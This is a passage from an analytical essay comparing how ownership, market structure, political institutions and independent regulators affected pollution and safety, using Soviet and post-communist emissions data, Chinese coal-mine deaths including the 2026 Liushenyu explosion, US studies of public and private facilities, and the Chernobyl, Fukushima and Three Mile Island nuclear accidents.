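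Soviet figures show a similar pattern. Between 1975 and 1982, emissions from factories and other fixed sources of air pollution fell by 12%, and monitored discharges of polluted water fell by 28%. The CIA thought that spending, enforcement and new administrative arrangements had done some good. But some official promises required less than they seemed to. In 1984, the Soviet Union promised to cut its cross-border sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%. It emitted nearly 25 million tonnes a year but admitted that only 1 to 2 million crossed its borders, so the promise required a cut of at most 600,000 tonnes.

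Governments could evidently reduce pollution under central planning when their leaders cared enough. But leaders usually cared more about output, and the public had few ways to change their priorities.

### What happened when planning ended

The collapse of communism around 1990 changed prices, ownership, regulators and the press within a few years. Pollution fell sharply, but so did industrial output. Vukina, Beghin and Solakoglu (1999), in *Transition to Markets and the Environment*, tried to separate the effects in 12 formerly planned economies. They split the growth rate of pollution, g, into two parts:

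g = growth of total output + Σ pᵢsᵢ

Here pᵢ is industry i's share of all pollution and sᵢ is the growth rate of its share of output. The first part is the scale effect. If all factories halve their production, pollution halves. The second is the composition effect, which is negative if, for example, a country moves from steel to food processing. The table shows average annual changes in the early 1990s for five of the countries.

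| Country | Scale effect | Composition effect for sulphur dioxide | Energy used per unit of national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | −1.3% | −1.8% | −1.4% |
| Hungary | −8.0% | −5.5% | −1.8% |
| Slovakia | −14.6% | +3.7% | −7.6% |
| Russia | −24.5% | −0.7% | +3.8% |
| Ukraine | −15.2% | +12.7% | +4.9% |

Falling output was the largest factor overall. Six countries moved towards cleaner industries and six towards dirtier ones, so the end of planning did not reliably produce a cleaner mix. Slovakia's mix became dirtier even though it was one of the most advanced reformers.

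Vukina and colleagues also compared the composition effects and energy use with scores for each country's reforms. Freer prices and trade were associated with a cleaner mix of industries and lower energy use. So were the early stages of privatisation and company restructuring, but later stages showed no clear further gain. Larger environmental funds, which governments financed mostly from pollution charges and fines, were also associated with a cleaner mix. Banking reform was, surprisingly, associated with a dirtier mix.

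These results are weaker than they look. The analysis has 168 observations, but they are 14 indicators for each of 12 countries, and the reform scores vary only between countries. The fuller version therefore estimates eight coefficients from effectively 12 cases. The study also lacked reliable emissions data, so it estimated pollution from each country's industrial output, assuming that every industry polluted as much per dollar of output as its American counterpart did in 1987. This method cannot detect reductions from equipment such as filters, which a better owner might install or a stricter inspector might require.

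Higher energy prices probably explain part of the improvement. Hughes had forecast that economic reform and more expensive energy would cut Eastern European emissions by nearly 50%, even without environmental policies. Energy use per unit of output fell in nine of the 12 countries. *Environment and Trade in Developing Economies* reports that it also fell by 30% in China between 1985 and 1997, while the Communist Party stayed in power. Market reforms can apparently reduce waste without democratic reform, which counts against the claim that political institutions alone determine how safely technology is developed.

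New regulators probably explain less of the early fall. The OECD found that pollution charges in Poland, Estonia and Russia mainly raised revenue. Poland's were among the highest in the world but still too low to change behaviour much. The old habit of case-by-case bargaining also survived in some countries. Mote describes Russian enterprises negotiating temporary pollution limits with local officials, and says non-payment of charges was common.

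The effect of press freedom is easier to isolate in the Soviet Union, because newspapers became more open under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost before the planned economy ended. Time reported that protesters in Priozyorsk had closed a major paper plant that was dumping waste into Lake Ladoga, the source of drinking water for six million people. Public criticism grew while the state still owned the factories, although Hill argues that a free press depends on private property. *Soviet and Post-Soviet Environmental Problems* concludes that glasnost made pollution a public issue but that conflicting demands on the government prevented much progress. After 1991, many Russians were too busy getting by to campaign, and Mote quotes an estimate that the number of environmental activists fell from millions to hundreds.

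### State firms under China's pollution targets

China kept five-year plans while introducing markets and private firms, so private and state-owned firms faced the same national pollution policy. *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maurel and Pernet, 2020) describes two attempts to reduce sulphur dioxide. The plan for 2001–2005 aimed for a 10% cut, but emissions rose by 45%. The next plan had the same national target, and emissions fell by 13%. Under the second plan, the central government set a clear target for each city it had singled out for sulphur control, and made local officials' promotion depend partly on meeting it. Soviet directors' bonuses had rewarded output in much the same way. The first plan also coincided with an industrial boom after China joined the World Trade Organization, so the new incentives may not explain the whole difference.

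Maurel and Pernet then examined which firms had responded by comparing heavily polluting industries with cleaner ones, in targeted and other cities, before and after 2006. The policy appeared to cut emissions from the dirtiest industries by 29–37% where state firms were absent, but had no significant effect in industries that state firms dominated. They calculate that the effect was 42% smaller where state firms had a large share of output. Their coefficients imply a bigger difference, with the estimated cut disappearing once state firms produced about 23% of an industry's output. They attribute the weaker effect to the soft budget constraint, since state firms had easier access to credit and more bargaining power over pollution charges.

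The timing makes the result less convincing. The data end in 2007, only two years into the new plan. Most of the estimated gap between targeted and other cities had appeared by 2005, before the new targets existed, although the yearly estimates are imprecise. Another limitation is that Maurel and Pernet measure state ownership by industry, so they cannot compare individual state and private plants.

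*Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?* finds that Chinese provinces where state firms were more dominant had lower sulphur dioxide emissions, though the effect was significant only in some provinces. Officials may find it easier to make state firms cut pollution, but they may also let those firms pollute more when they want growth.

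## Ownership and official incentives compared within one country

Public and private plants in the same country share most of the conditions that differed between Soviet and Western factories, such as prices, courts and newspapers. In the United States, city governments and private companies both run power plants, hospitals and waterworks, and the same federal laws on air and drinking water apply to both. Two reforms also provide evidence. American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete to sell electricity, and China's central government handed management of its main state coal mines to the provinces, then took back safety supervision three years later.

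### Why a fine might move a company more than a city

A plant's managers will probably obey a rule if obeying it costs less than the likely consequences of breaking it. Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), argue that obeying costs public agencies more than it costs companies, and that breaking the rule costs them less. In symbols, a plant obeys if

C + R < qF + L

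Here C is the price of the equipment, R is the cost of getting the money approved, and F is the fine. q is the chance that a regulator imposes the fine and it survives an appeal, and L is any further loss, such as lost customers or a lower share price. C and F are the same for cities and companies. R is higher for a city, whose managers must win political support for higher charges. A company can often add the cost to its prices or, if the government sets its prices, apply for an increase through a legal procedure. L is lower for the city, which has no shareholders and usually no competitors.

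Agencies also have allies in legislatures, which lowers q. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation. Regulators also have reasons to be lenient. A fine on a public agency falls on the public they are supposed to protect, and a threat of closure is rarely believable because, as Konisky and Teodoro point out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly put the Navy out of business.

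Suppose a filter costs $1 million and the fine for not having one is $2 million. A company can raise the money easily, has a 50% chance of paying the fine if it goes without the filter, and expects $0.3 million of other losses in that case. Its expected loss without the filter is $1.3 million, so it buys one. A city has only a 40% chance of paying the fine and expects no other losses, but buying the filter would add $0.2 million in political costs. It expects to lose $0.8 million without the filter and $1.2 million with it, so it would buy one only if the fine exceeded $3 million. These invented numbers show how a city can be hard to deter even without the soft budget constraint that protected Soviet factories.

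In 1977, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded from this problem that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation might be incompatible, so people who wanted more regulation might do better to leave management in private hands.

### Public and private plants under the same laws

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They controlled for state, year, facility size, previous violations, and local poverty and unemployment. Government-owned facilities broke the rules more often than private ones on all four measures.

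| Type of violation | Relative difference at public facilities | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-compliance with the air law during a year | +9% | about 1 percentage point |
| Serious non-compliance with the air law during a year | +20% | about 1 percentage point |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | +14% | 0.02 violations per utility per year |
| Failure to test water or report the results | +29% | 0.18 violations per utility per year |

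The differences are smaller in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. About 11% of power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in an average year, so a 9% increase means roughly one more noncompliant facility in every hundred. The difference in unsafe water comes to one extra violation per utility every fifty years. The difference in testing and reporting is larger, at one extra violation every five or six years. It is also better evidence about management, because a utility's own staff are responsible for taking samples, while contaminants may come from a dirty river that supplies its water.

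Government-owned power plants and hospitals that broke the air law were also about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones, a gap of about five percentage points. Public water utilities were three percentage points less likely than private ones to face formal action after a violation, but that difference could be due to chance.

Ownership may not have caused all of this. A company can decline to buy a decrepit waterworks in a poor town, but the town still has to run it, and adjusting for local poverty may not fully account for that. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air analysis to all types of large polluters, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. On the other hand, the data include only recorded violations, so if regulators overlook more violations at public plants, the real gap is wider than the measured one.

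Another American study found nearly the reverse. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, from the University of Kansas's Institute for Policy & Social Research, summarises work on waste water by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson. They followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states month by month from 1997 to 2016. Government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private facilities showed no significant response.

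Of the government facilities, 1,346 were municipal sewage works, which exceeded their pollution limits more often than private facilities but reported more diligently. They also faced enforcement more often, which does not fit the idea that regulators go easy on fellow officials. The other 441 included public hospitals and power plants, the kinds of facility that Konisky and Teodoro studied under the air law. These exceeded their pollution limits less often than private facilities, even though regulators paid them less attention.

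The two studies conflict partly because they measure different things. An agency can break the rules more often than a company and still improve more after a penalty, because it has more room to improve. But the theory behind the first study predicts that penalties affect agencies less than companies, and in the waste-water data they affected agencies more. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that managers of public plants respond to institutional and other non-financial pressures. A city official may dislike being named as a polluter even if taxpayers cover the fine. Penalties may also have affected private plants, but by too little for the study to detect.

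These results give little evidence that a change of owner transforms safety. The differences between public and private owners are mostly small, and neither kind is consistently safer. However, all these facilities operate under fairly demanding federal laws, backed up by courts and newspapers. Public and private owners could behave much less alike where nobody inspects them. The studies also reveal little about the effects of competition, since a water utility is usually a local monopoly whoever owns it.

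### Selling reactors into a competitive market

From the late 1990s, many American states stopped setting the price of electricity and let generating companies compete on wholesale markets. Utilities then sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers; the typical sale took place in 2001. The sales are evidence about the effects of market structure, not state ownership, because most of the sellers were already private companies. A reactor's income now depended on selling power at the market price, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

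Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved instead. The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept:

effect of sale = (sold after − sold before) − (kept after − kept before)

Suppose malfunctions fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. Because the unsold reactors also improved, the method attributes only 0.2 of the 0.5 drop to the sales. It also removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as older designs among the sold reactors. The estimate can still be wrong if malfunctions would have changed differently in the two groups without the sales, for example if utilities sold reactors that had just had an unusually bad period and would have recovered anyway.

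The measures were unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and the radiation that workers received. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports reductions in all of them at the sold reactors, but describes the estimates as noisy because such events are infrequent. Read cautiously, the results suggest that competition did not make these measures worse and may have improved them. Other economists had found that the sales raised generation by ten percentage points, and running more could have exposed the plants to more accidents.

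The likely explanation is that an idle reactor became very expensive for its owner. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day. Fuel is a small part of its costs, so the owner loses most of that money when the reactor shuts down. Under the old system, regulators let a utility charge prices that covered its costs, so an outage cost it less. The new owners therefore had more reason to maintain their equipment, and good maintenance prevents both outages and accidents. Some buyers already ran several reactors, so their experience may also have helped.

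Competition seems to have reduced harm here, as the interaction claim allows when inspection is strong enough. Hausman thinks the result depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner with $960,000 a day at stake would have a strong reason to keep a faulty reactor running. The incentive to operate safely also weakens towards the end of a plant's life, since an owner who expects to close it soon has few future profits to protect and may skip repairs.

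The main gap in this evidence is that the study cannot measure the risk of a meltdown. It assumes that this risk rises and falls with fires and malfunctions. That seems reasonable for accidents that begin with poor maintenance, but less convincing for a rare event such as a large earthquake, where safety depends on expensive protection that does not increase the plant's output in a normal year. The sales also did not change the legal limit on owners' liability for such a disaster.

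### Who supervises a Chinese coal mine

The Chinese reforms changed who managed and supervised the state's mines, but the state still owned them. Chinese coal mining was exceptionally dangerous at the time. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) reports that at least 3,598 people died in Chinese coal mines in 2007, compared with 34 in the United States. China mined a little over twice as much coal, so its death rate per tonne was nearly fifty times as high.

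In March 1998, the central government handed management of its key coal mines to provincial governments. In February 2001, it set up a national coal-mine safety administration and took supervision back. Jia and Nie compare death rates in these mines during the three years of provincial control with those in 1995–1997 and 2001–2005. They argue that provincial control made it easier for mines and local officials to collude.

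In their model, a mine can dig coal safely or use a cheaper method that sometimes kills people. The cheaper method needs the local government's permission, which the mine buys with a share k of its revenue after tax. The local government also keeps a share s of the tax on coal, which the state levies at rate t. A bigger bribe brings in more per tonne but leads the mine to dig fewer tonnes, so the most profitable bribe for the local government is

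k = (1 − t − st) / (2(1 − t))

In the model, the more a local government gains from coal, the less it charges for permission to dig dangerously, and the more attractive the dangerous method becomes. With a tax rate of 20%, officials ask for half of the mine's revenue if they keep none of the tax and three-eighths if they keep all of it. The mine accepts if the extra profit exceeds mpf, where p is the chance of an accident, m the chance that the authorities detect it and f the fine. Publicity is assumed to make detection more likely, so newspapers discourage collusion. Distrust between the two sides also discourages it, because neither can take an illegal agreement to court.

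Death rates rose sharply under provincial control. Increased output alone does not explain the rise, since provinces with higher output tended to have lower death rates. Jia and Nie also collected the biographies of all 71 vice-governors responsible for safety. During the provincial years, death rates were about twice as high where this official was a native of the province. Natives would presumably have found it easier to strike deals with local managers. Death rates were lower in provinces that published more newspapers per person, though Jia and Nie call this finding very preliminary. The state owns China's newspapers, so their main effect may have been to help the central government monitor local officials.

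All the key mines changed hands at the same time, so the difference between periods could reflect something else, such as the slump in the coal trade in those years. The comparison between native and outside officials is more persuasive because both groups faced the same slump. Concealment probably doesn't explain the result either, because officials who took bribes from mines had good reason to hide deaths. If they did, deaths rose by more than the records show.

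This evidence counts against the idea that public ownership makes a developer safe. It also suggests that a political institution can matter a great deal without being democratic, because China did not become more democratic between 1999 and 2001. Before 1998, a single coal ministry was responsible for both output and safety. The 2001 reform therefore separated promoting the industry from regulating it, as well as moving supervision to the central government.

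### Companies that hire former officials

The same problem can arise in companies. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied 276 companies on the Chinese stock market from 2008 to 2013, covering nine hazardous industries, mainly chemicals, metals, construction and coal. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor, a vice-mayor or a more senior official.

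Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is about eight deaths per decade instead of two. After adjusting for other differences, Fisman and Wang estimated that the connected companies' death rate was two to three times that of the others. The state owned more of the connected companies, but adjusting for its share left the results unchanged, so state ownership does not explain the gap.

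Fisman and Wang looked at companies that gained or lost a connected executive, and found that the same company had a higher death rate while it had connections. Permanent differences between companies, such as dangerous ones having more use for former officials, therefore can't explain this result. But a company might still hire a former official just as it moves into riskier work, and its death rate would then rise even if the official did no harm.

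The pattern of enforcement suggests how connections could lead to deaths. In years without a fatal accident, the press reported no major safety violations at connected companies, while just under 5% of comparable companies had one. In years with a fatal accident, the two groups had the same rate. Connections seem to have kept inspectors away before an accident but not to have protected the company after one. Investors apparently understood this. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, shares in connected companies fell by up to 9% relative to those in other companies, and many of the connected executives soon left.

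The central government had meanwhile tried to make officials care more about deaths. From 2004, it gave each province an annual "death ceiling", which the province divided among its cities. Some provinces then adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred local officials from promotion if deaths exceeded their ceiling. The first province adopted such a rule in 2005, and 11 of the 31 still had none in mid-2014. Because provinces adopted the rules at different times, Fisman and Wang could compare companies before and after. Death rates fell under the rules, mainly at connected companies, as one would expect if inspectors had been lenient with those companies and now had a personal reason to stop.

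Provinces chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that depended most on coal were most likely to do so, so the result is only suggestive. The rules may also have had an unwanted side effect, since connected companies paid fewer pollution fines after provinces adopted them. Tying promotion to deaths gives officials no reason to limit pollution. Fisman and Wang suspect that companies which could no longer use their influence to avoid safety rules used it to avoid environmental ones.

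### Why deaths in Chinese mines fell

By official count, deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from almost 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 250 in 2020. Output more than doubled over the same period, so the death rate per tonne fell even further. The new national inspectors and the promotion rules are an obvious explanation, but they were not the only changes.

The government also closed tens of thousands of small mines. China had around 80,000 coal mines in the mid-1990s and under 5,000 by the end of 2020. Small mines were much more dangerous than large ones, so closing them would have lowered the average death rate even if no surviving mine had improved. As a hypothetical example, if small mines dug 40% of the coal with 8 deaths per million tonnes, and large mines dug the rest with 1, the average would be 3.8. If large mines then took over all the production, the average would fall to 1, a drop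 of 74%. Closures would therefore account for most of a 95% drop, but the large mines would also have had to cut their own death rate by about 80%.

Closing small mines concentrates the industry, so this part of the improvement came through a change in market structure, but it may have had little to do with competition. Small mines often lacked proper ventilation and had close ties to village and township governments. Closures also made inspection easier by reducing the number of mines from about 80,000 in the mid-1990s to about 5,000 by 2020. The mines closed because the government ordered it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of market structure from that of political institutions.

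Money helped too. From 2004, coal companies had to set aside funds for safety, which averaged just over 1% of revenue at the listed firms that Fisman and Wang studied. China was also becoming much richer, and machines were replacing miners in the most dangerous jobs. All these changes overlapped, so national totals alone cannot separate their effects.

### Deaths that nobody reports

Some of the decline in recorded deaths may be false. An official with a ceiling of 50 deaths and 49 recorded by November can protect a promotion by preventing the next two deaths or by hiding them. Mine owners had reasons to hide deaths even before the ceilings existed. When a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County in 2001, local officials helped the owner cover it up. The head of the county was later found to have taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

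When disclosure rules became stricter in 2008, the share of listed companies in the sample that reported at least one workplace death rose eightfold in a single year. The ceilings had begun four years earlier, so companies had been leaving out many deaths while officials' targets depended on the count. Fisman and Wang found that coal had one of the smallest gaps between connected and unconnected companies of any industry, and suggest that deaths may be easier to conceal at isolated mines.

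Large accidents are harder to hide. For accidents that killed three or more people after 2008, company and government records largely matched, and the press reported none that were missing from official sources. So although underreporting could exaggerate the decline considerably, it is unlikely to account for all of it. ABC Color's *Bajo investigación dos funcionarios por accidente minero que causó 82 muertos* (2026) reports more recent official figures, which put deaths in all Chinese mining at over 3,000 between 2018 and 2023, down 53.6% from the previous five years.

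### The Liushenyu explosion

On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province killed at least 82 people, making it China's deadliest mining accident since 2009. The Straits Times' *Hidden tunnels, fake doors* reports the investigation's first findings. The mine kept one set of plans for inspectors and another showing where miners really worked. When inspectors came, someone outside tipped off the workers, who closed fake doors made of wire mesh and sacking sprayed with mortar, and smeared them with coal ash to match the tunnel walls. The official log showed 124 people underground on the day of the explosion, but there were 247. The unlogged workers had no location trackers, which hampered the rescue.

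A private company owned the mine. HK01's *山西煤礦爆炸釀82死 調查揭「陰陽圖紙、通報人數不準」等黑幕* (2026), which carries an investigation by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that contractors supplied many of the miners and were paid by the tonne of coal or the metre of tunnel. One miner said the mine left safety to the contractors. Soviet factory directors had similar reasons to put output first, although their bonuses depended on meeting a plan rather than on sales.

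Shanxi approved Liushenyu in 2009 under the policy of closing and merging small mines, so concentrating the industry did not guarantee that mines would be run carefully. According to HK01, most of the hidden coal faces that inspectors have found since 2023 were in private mines and in small and medium-sized ones. That may mean private owners cheat more, but a comparison would require the number of mines of each kind that the inspectors searched.

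The coal from the hidden tunnels went untaxed, so unlike in Jia and Nie's model, the local government had no revenue to gain from ignoring them. Either the mine fooled its inspectors or some of them had private reasons to ignore the tunnels. The safety supervisors the regulator had posted at the mine achieved little. Zhang's *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account* (2026) reports that the county's Communist Party chief, who is now under investigation, had visited a few months before the explosion. In July, anti-corruption investigators opened a case against the head of the province's mine-safety bureau. Associated Press' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) notes that they gave no details of the suspected violations, so it isn't yet clear whether the case concerns this mine.

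China punishes officials after fatal accidents. When seven miners died in Yunnan province in December 2025, investigators recommended action against 40 people, 20 of them officials, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *云南镇雄煤矿事故调查结果* (2026). These penalties give officials a reason to prevent deaths, but the prospect of losing their careers also gives them a reason to hide accidents. Liushenyu's regulators had a chance to act earlier. When they discovered hidden coal faces there in 2025, Chinese law already allowed them to suspend the mine's licence or close it, but they fined the company and it continued digging.

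## Independent inspection: the record of nuclear power

Inspectors need legal power to stop dangerous work, but the Liushenyu explosion showed that this isn't enough. They also have to recognise the danger, so they need to see the developer's records and have staff who can check its calculations. A regulator that can't pay for its own experts has to rely on the industry's, and will probably approve whatever the developer submits. The regulator's chief also needs protection from dismissal by anyone who wants the work to continue, such as a minister with production targets.

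An independent regulator inspects an activity without owning or promoting it, and the owners and promoters cannot easily overrule it. Nuclear power allows a comparison because both states and private companies have run reactors, with and without such a regulator. The table shows each country's worst accident in the period.

| | Regulator not independent | Independent regulator |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned reactors | Soviet Union: Chernobyl, 1986 | France since 2006: no major accident |
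| Mainly private reactors | Japan before 2011 reforms: Fukushima, 2011 | United States since 1975: Three Mile Island, 1979 |

Neither the Soviet Union nor Japan had an independent regulator, and both had a catastrophe, although the Soviet reactors were state-owned and the Japanese ones private. The United States had an independent regulator, and its accident at Three Mile Island did far less harm. Four cases could easily fall into this pattern by chance. The inquiries into the accidents are more informative than the count because investigators found out who had known about the danger and why nobody had acted.

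### The fault in Chernobyl's control rods

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a safety test at low power. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The shutdown probably caused much of the surge.

Control rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear reaction going, so lowering the rods into a reactor normally slows the reaction. In this Soviet design, the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. The operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor. With only seven, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for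 the first eight seconds. The design also made any surge worse. As the cooling water turned to steam, the reaction sped up, which produced more heat and more steam.

Soviet experts had known about both flaws for years, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by a safety advisory group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The group attached the findings of a Soviet commission led by the engineer Nikolai Steinberg. The warnings began in 1975 with an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad. The Kurchatov Institute, the design's scientific supervisor, then called for a faster shutdown system, but nobody installed one. Officials blamed the accident on a manufacturing defect, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned its real causes.

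In late 1983, engineers discovered the effect of the rods while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl, including the one that later exploded. In December the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangers. The engineers proposed redesigning the rods and, until that was done, limiting how many could be fully raised. In February 1984 the chief designers told every RBMK plant that they intended to set the limit at 150 of the 211 rods, but they never did.

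The plants had therefore received a warning of sorts, but the operating instructions didn't include it. The instructions presented the 15-rod minimum as a way to keep power evenly distributed across a very large reactor, and the operators didn't know that the emergency shutdown depended on it. They also couldn't easily check the rod count, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

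The designers seem to have kept quiet mainly because they didn't understand how serious the problem was. Many believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and nobody had studied how the reactor behaved at low power. But they knew how to make the reactor safer. Less than six weeks after the explosion, they announced improvements that included keeping more rods in it.

### An inspectorate inside the industry

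The Soviet nuclear inspectorate lacked independence, authority and resources. Until 1984 it was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design. After that it still belonged to the state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. Even in 1991, Steinberg's commission found that Soviet nuclear regulators had no legal basis, no economic means of control, and not enough staff or money to do their job.

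The Soviet inspectors also lacked the knowledge to challenge the designers. *Three Decades after Chernobyl* (Muellner, 2019) describes a design calculation in which the reaction would eventually die down if the cooling channels filled with steam. The regulator accepted it, but in reality the reaction would have accelerated sharply. In 1975 the inspectors also approved a safety report that listed no departures from Soviet rules, but Steinberg's commission later found that the design had broken nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations.

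No competitor forced the Soviet Union to build the RBMK. A study for the Chernobyl site had ranked it last of three designs, but Soviet factories could supply its parts more easily. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the government wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export oil and gas, and that economics always took priority over safety. He thought the ministry's immunity from "external oversight, criticism or competition" had made it arrogant. If he was right, a rival designer might have made the ministry more careful.

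### How the blame shifted from the operators

In August 1986, Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking the rules. The agency's advisers accepted most of this account in their first report, INSAG-1. Six years later, INSAG-7 revised several of the accusations.

| Accusation in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No such rule existed before the accident |
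| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They kept too few control rods in the reactor | True, but they did not know why it was dangerous |

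The IAEA's advisers still held the operators partly to blame. When the reactor failed to reach the power planned for the test, the staff changed the plan on the spot instead of stopping, which the advisers called the most reprehensible of the staff's actions. But the advisers now put more emphasis on the reactor's design and on a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production.

Steinberg says that in June 1986 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, put most of the blame on the designers, two months before the scientists in Vienna blamed the operators. A court gave the plant's chief engineer and his deputy long prison sentences. When Steinberg investigated the accident for the state regulator a few years later, the design institutes refused to hand over the reactor's data. His team found copies among the evidence from the criminal case, which the Supreme Court kept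 in a separate room because the papers were radioactive.

### Fukushima's sea wall

Japan's reactors belonged mainly to private companies. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 15 metres high came over its 5.1-metre sea wall. The water flooded the basements that held the emergency generators and batteries. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down, and about 154,000 people had to leave their homes.

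The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents* reports that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had repeatedly ignored estimates, some from its own experts, that the wall was too low. The Japanese parliament's independent commission found that the causes of the accident had been foreseeable. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators, and TEPCO".

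Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. If officials had ordered TEPCO to raise the seawall, they would have been admitting that a plant their ministry supported was unsafe. Foreign experts reviewed the regulatory system in 2007, but it still had serious deficiencies four years later.

Much the same thing had happened at Chernobyl. In both cases, experts identified a danger, the developer put off dealing with it, and the inspectors worked for people who wanted the reactors to run. Private ownership didn't prevent this at Fukushima, even though the accident nearly bankrupted TEPCO. Democracy didn't prevent it either. Japan had competitive elections, courts and a free press, but these didn't guarantee that the nuclear industry would have an independent inspector.

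### How the United States split its regulator

The United States once had a similar arrangement, in which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes how the commission, the electricity companies and a friendly congressional committee protected one another's interests, and how outsiders broke up the alliance.

In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission had to assess reactors' environmental effects itself instead of relying on the companies' reports. Licensing stopped for 18 months. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the commission to "fight the industry's political, social and commercial battles". At the long public hearings on emergency cooling that followed, activists accused the commission of suppressing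 information and intimidating staff who disagreed.

In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975. The friendly congressional committee was dissolved in 1977, after several long-serving members had retired or lost their seats. Courts, public hearings and elections therefore helped to make the inspector independent. The law gave the new agency's commissioners fixed terms and some protection from dismissal, though the White House has put pressure on them since 2025.

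### Why Three Mile Island still happened

On 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor. They feared that the pressure would rise too high, so they stopped the emergency cooling water, and part of the fuel melted. The reactor vessel held, and little radiation escaped.

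Similar valves had failed before. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that operators who knew about those failures might have shut off the leak. A presidential commission found that nobody had properly collected and passed on such lessons. It also criticised the regulator for treating compliance with narrow rules as safety, and for concentrating on large accidents while neglecting small equipment failures. The regulator was independent and had legal power, but it had not learned enough from the reactors it inspected.

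The Bulletin points out that none of the three countries had an independent regulator when it licensed these reactors. This only partly excuses the new American commission, which gave the second reactor at Three Mile Island its operating licence in 1978, although construction there had begun under the old commission.

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American inquiry published its findings within the year, and the industry set up an institute through which operators inspect one another. Soviet officials, by contrast, learned little from that accident or from their own near Leningrad.

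### Whether longer reviews made reactors safer

Benson also tested whether closer scrutiny improved safety. The study counted the incident reports that the operators of 115 American reactors filed each month from 1984 to 2020, covering events such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. It compared reactors in the same year and adjusted for their age and size, their builders' experience and local politics. A 1% longer wait for an operating licence went with 0.4% fewer reports. If one reactor waited m times as long as another, its expected number of reports was therefore

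m^(−0.4)

times the other's. Reactors licensed before the Calvert Cliffs ruling had waited 21 months on average, and those whose applications came after it waited 82 months, or 3.9 times as long. Since 3.9^(−0.4) is about 0.58, the longer wait went with 42% fewer reports.

Benson doesn't claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. A longer wait for the earlier construction permit had no clear relationship with incidents, though it should also have helped if scrutiny makes reactors safer. Companies also applied for operating licences while they were still building, so a company that ran short of money and stopped work would wait longer without facing stricter inspectors. The reports mostly concern minor events, which may be a poor guide to the risk of a meltdown. Changes after licensing probably mattered more, since a typical reactor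 filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than it did in 1984.

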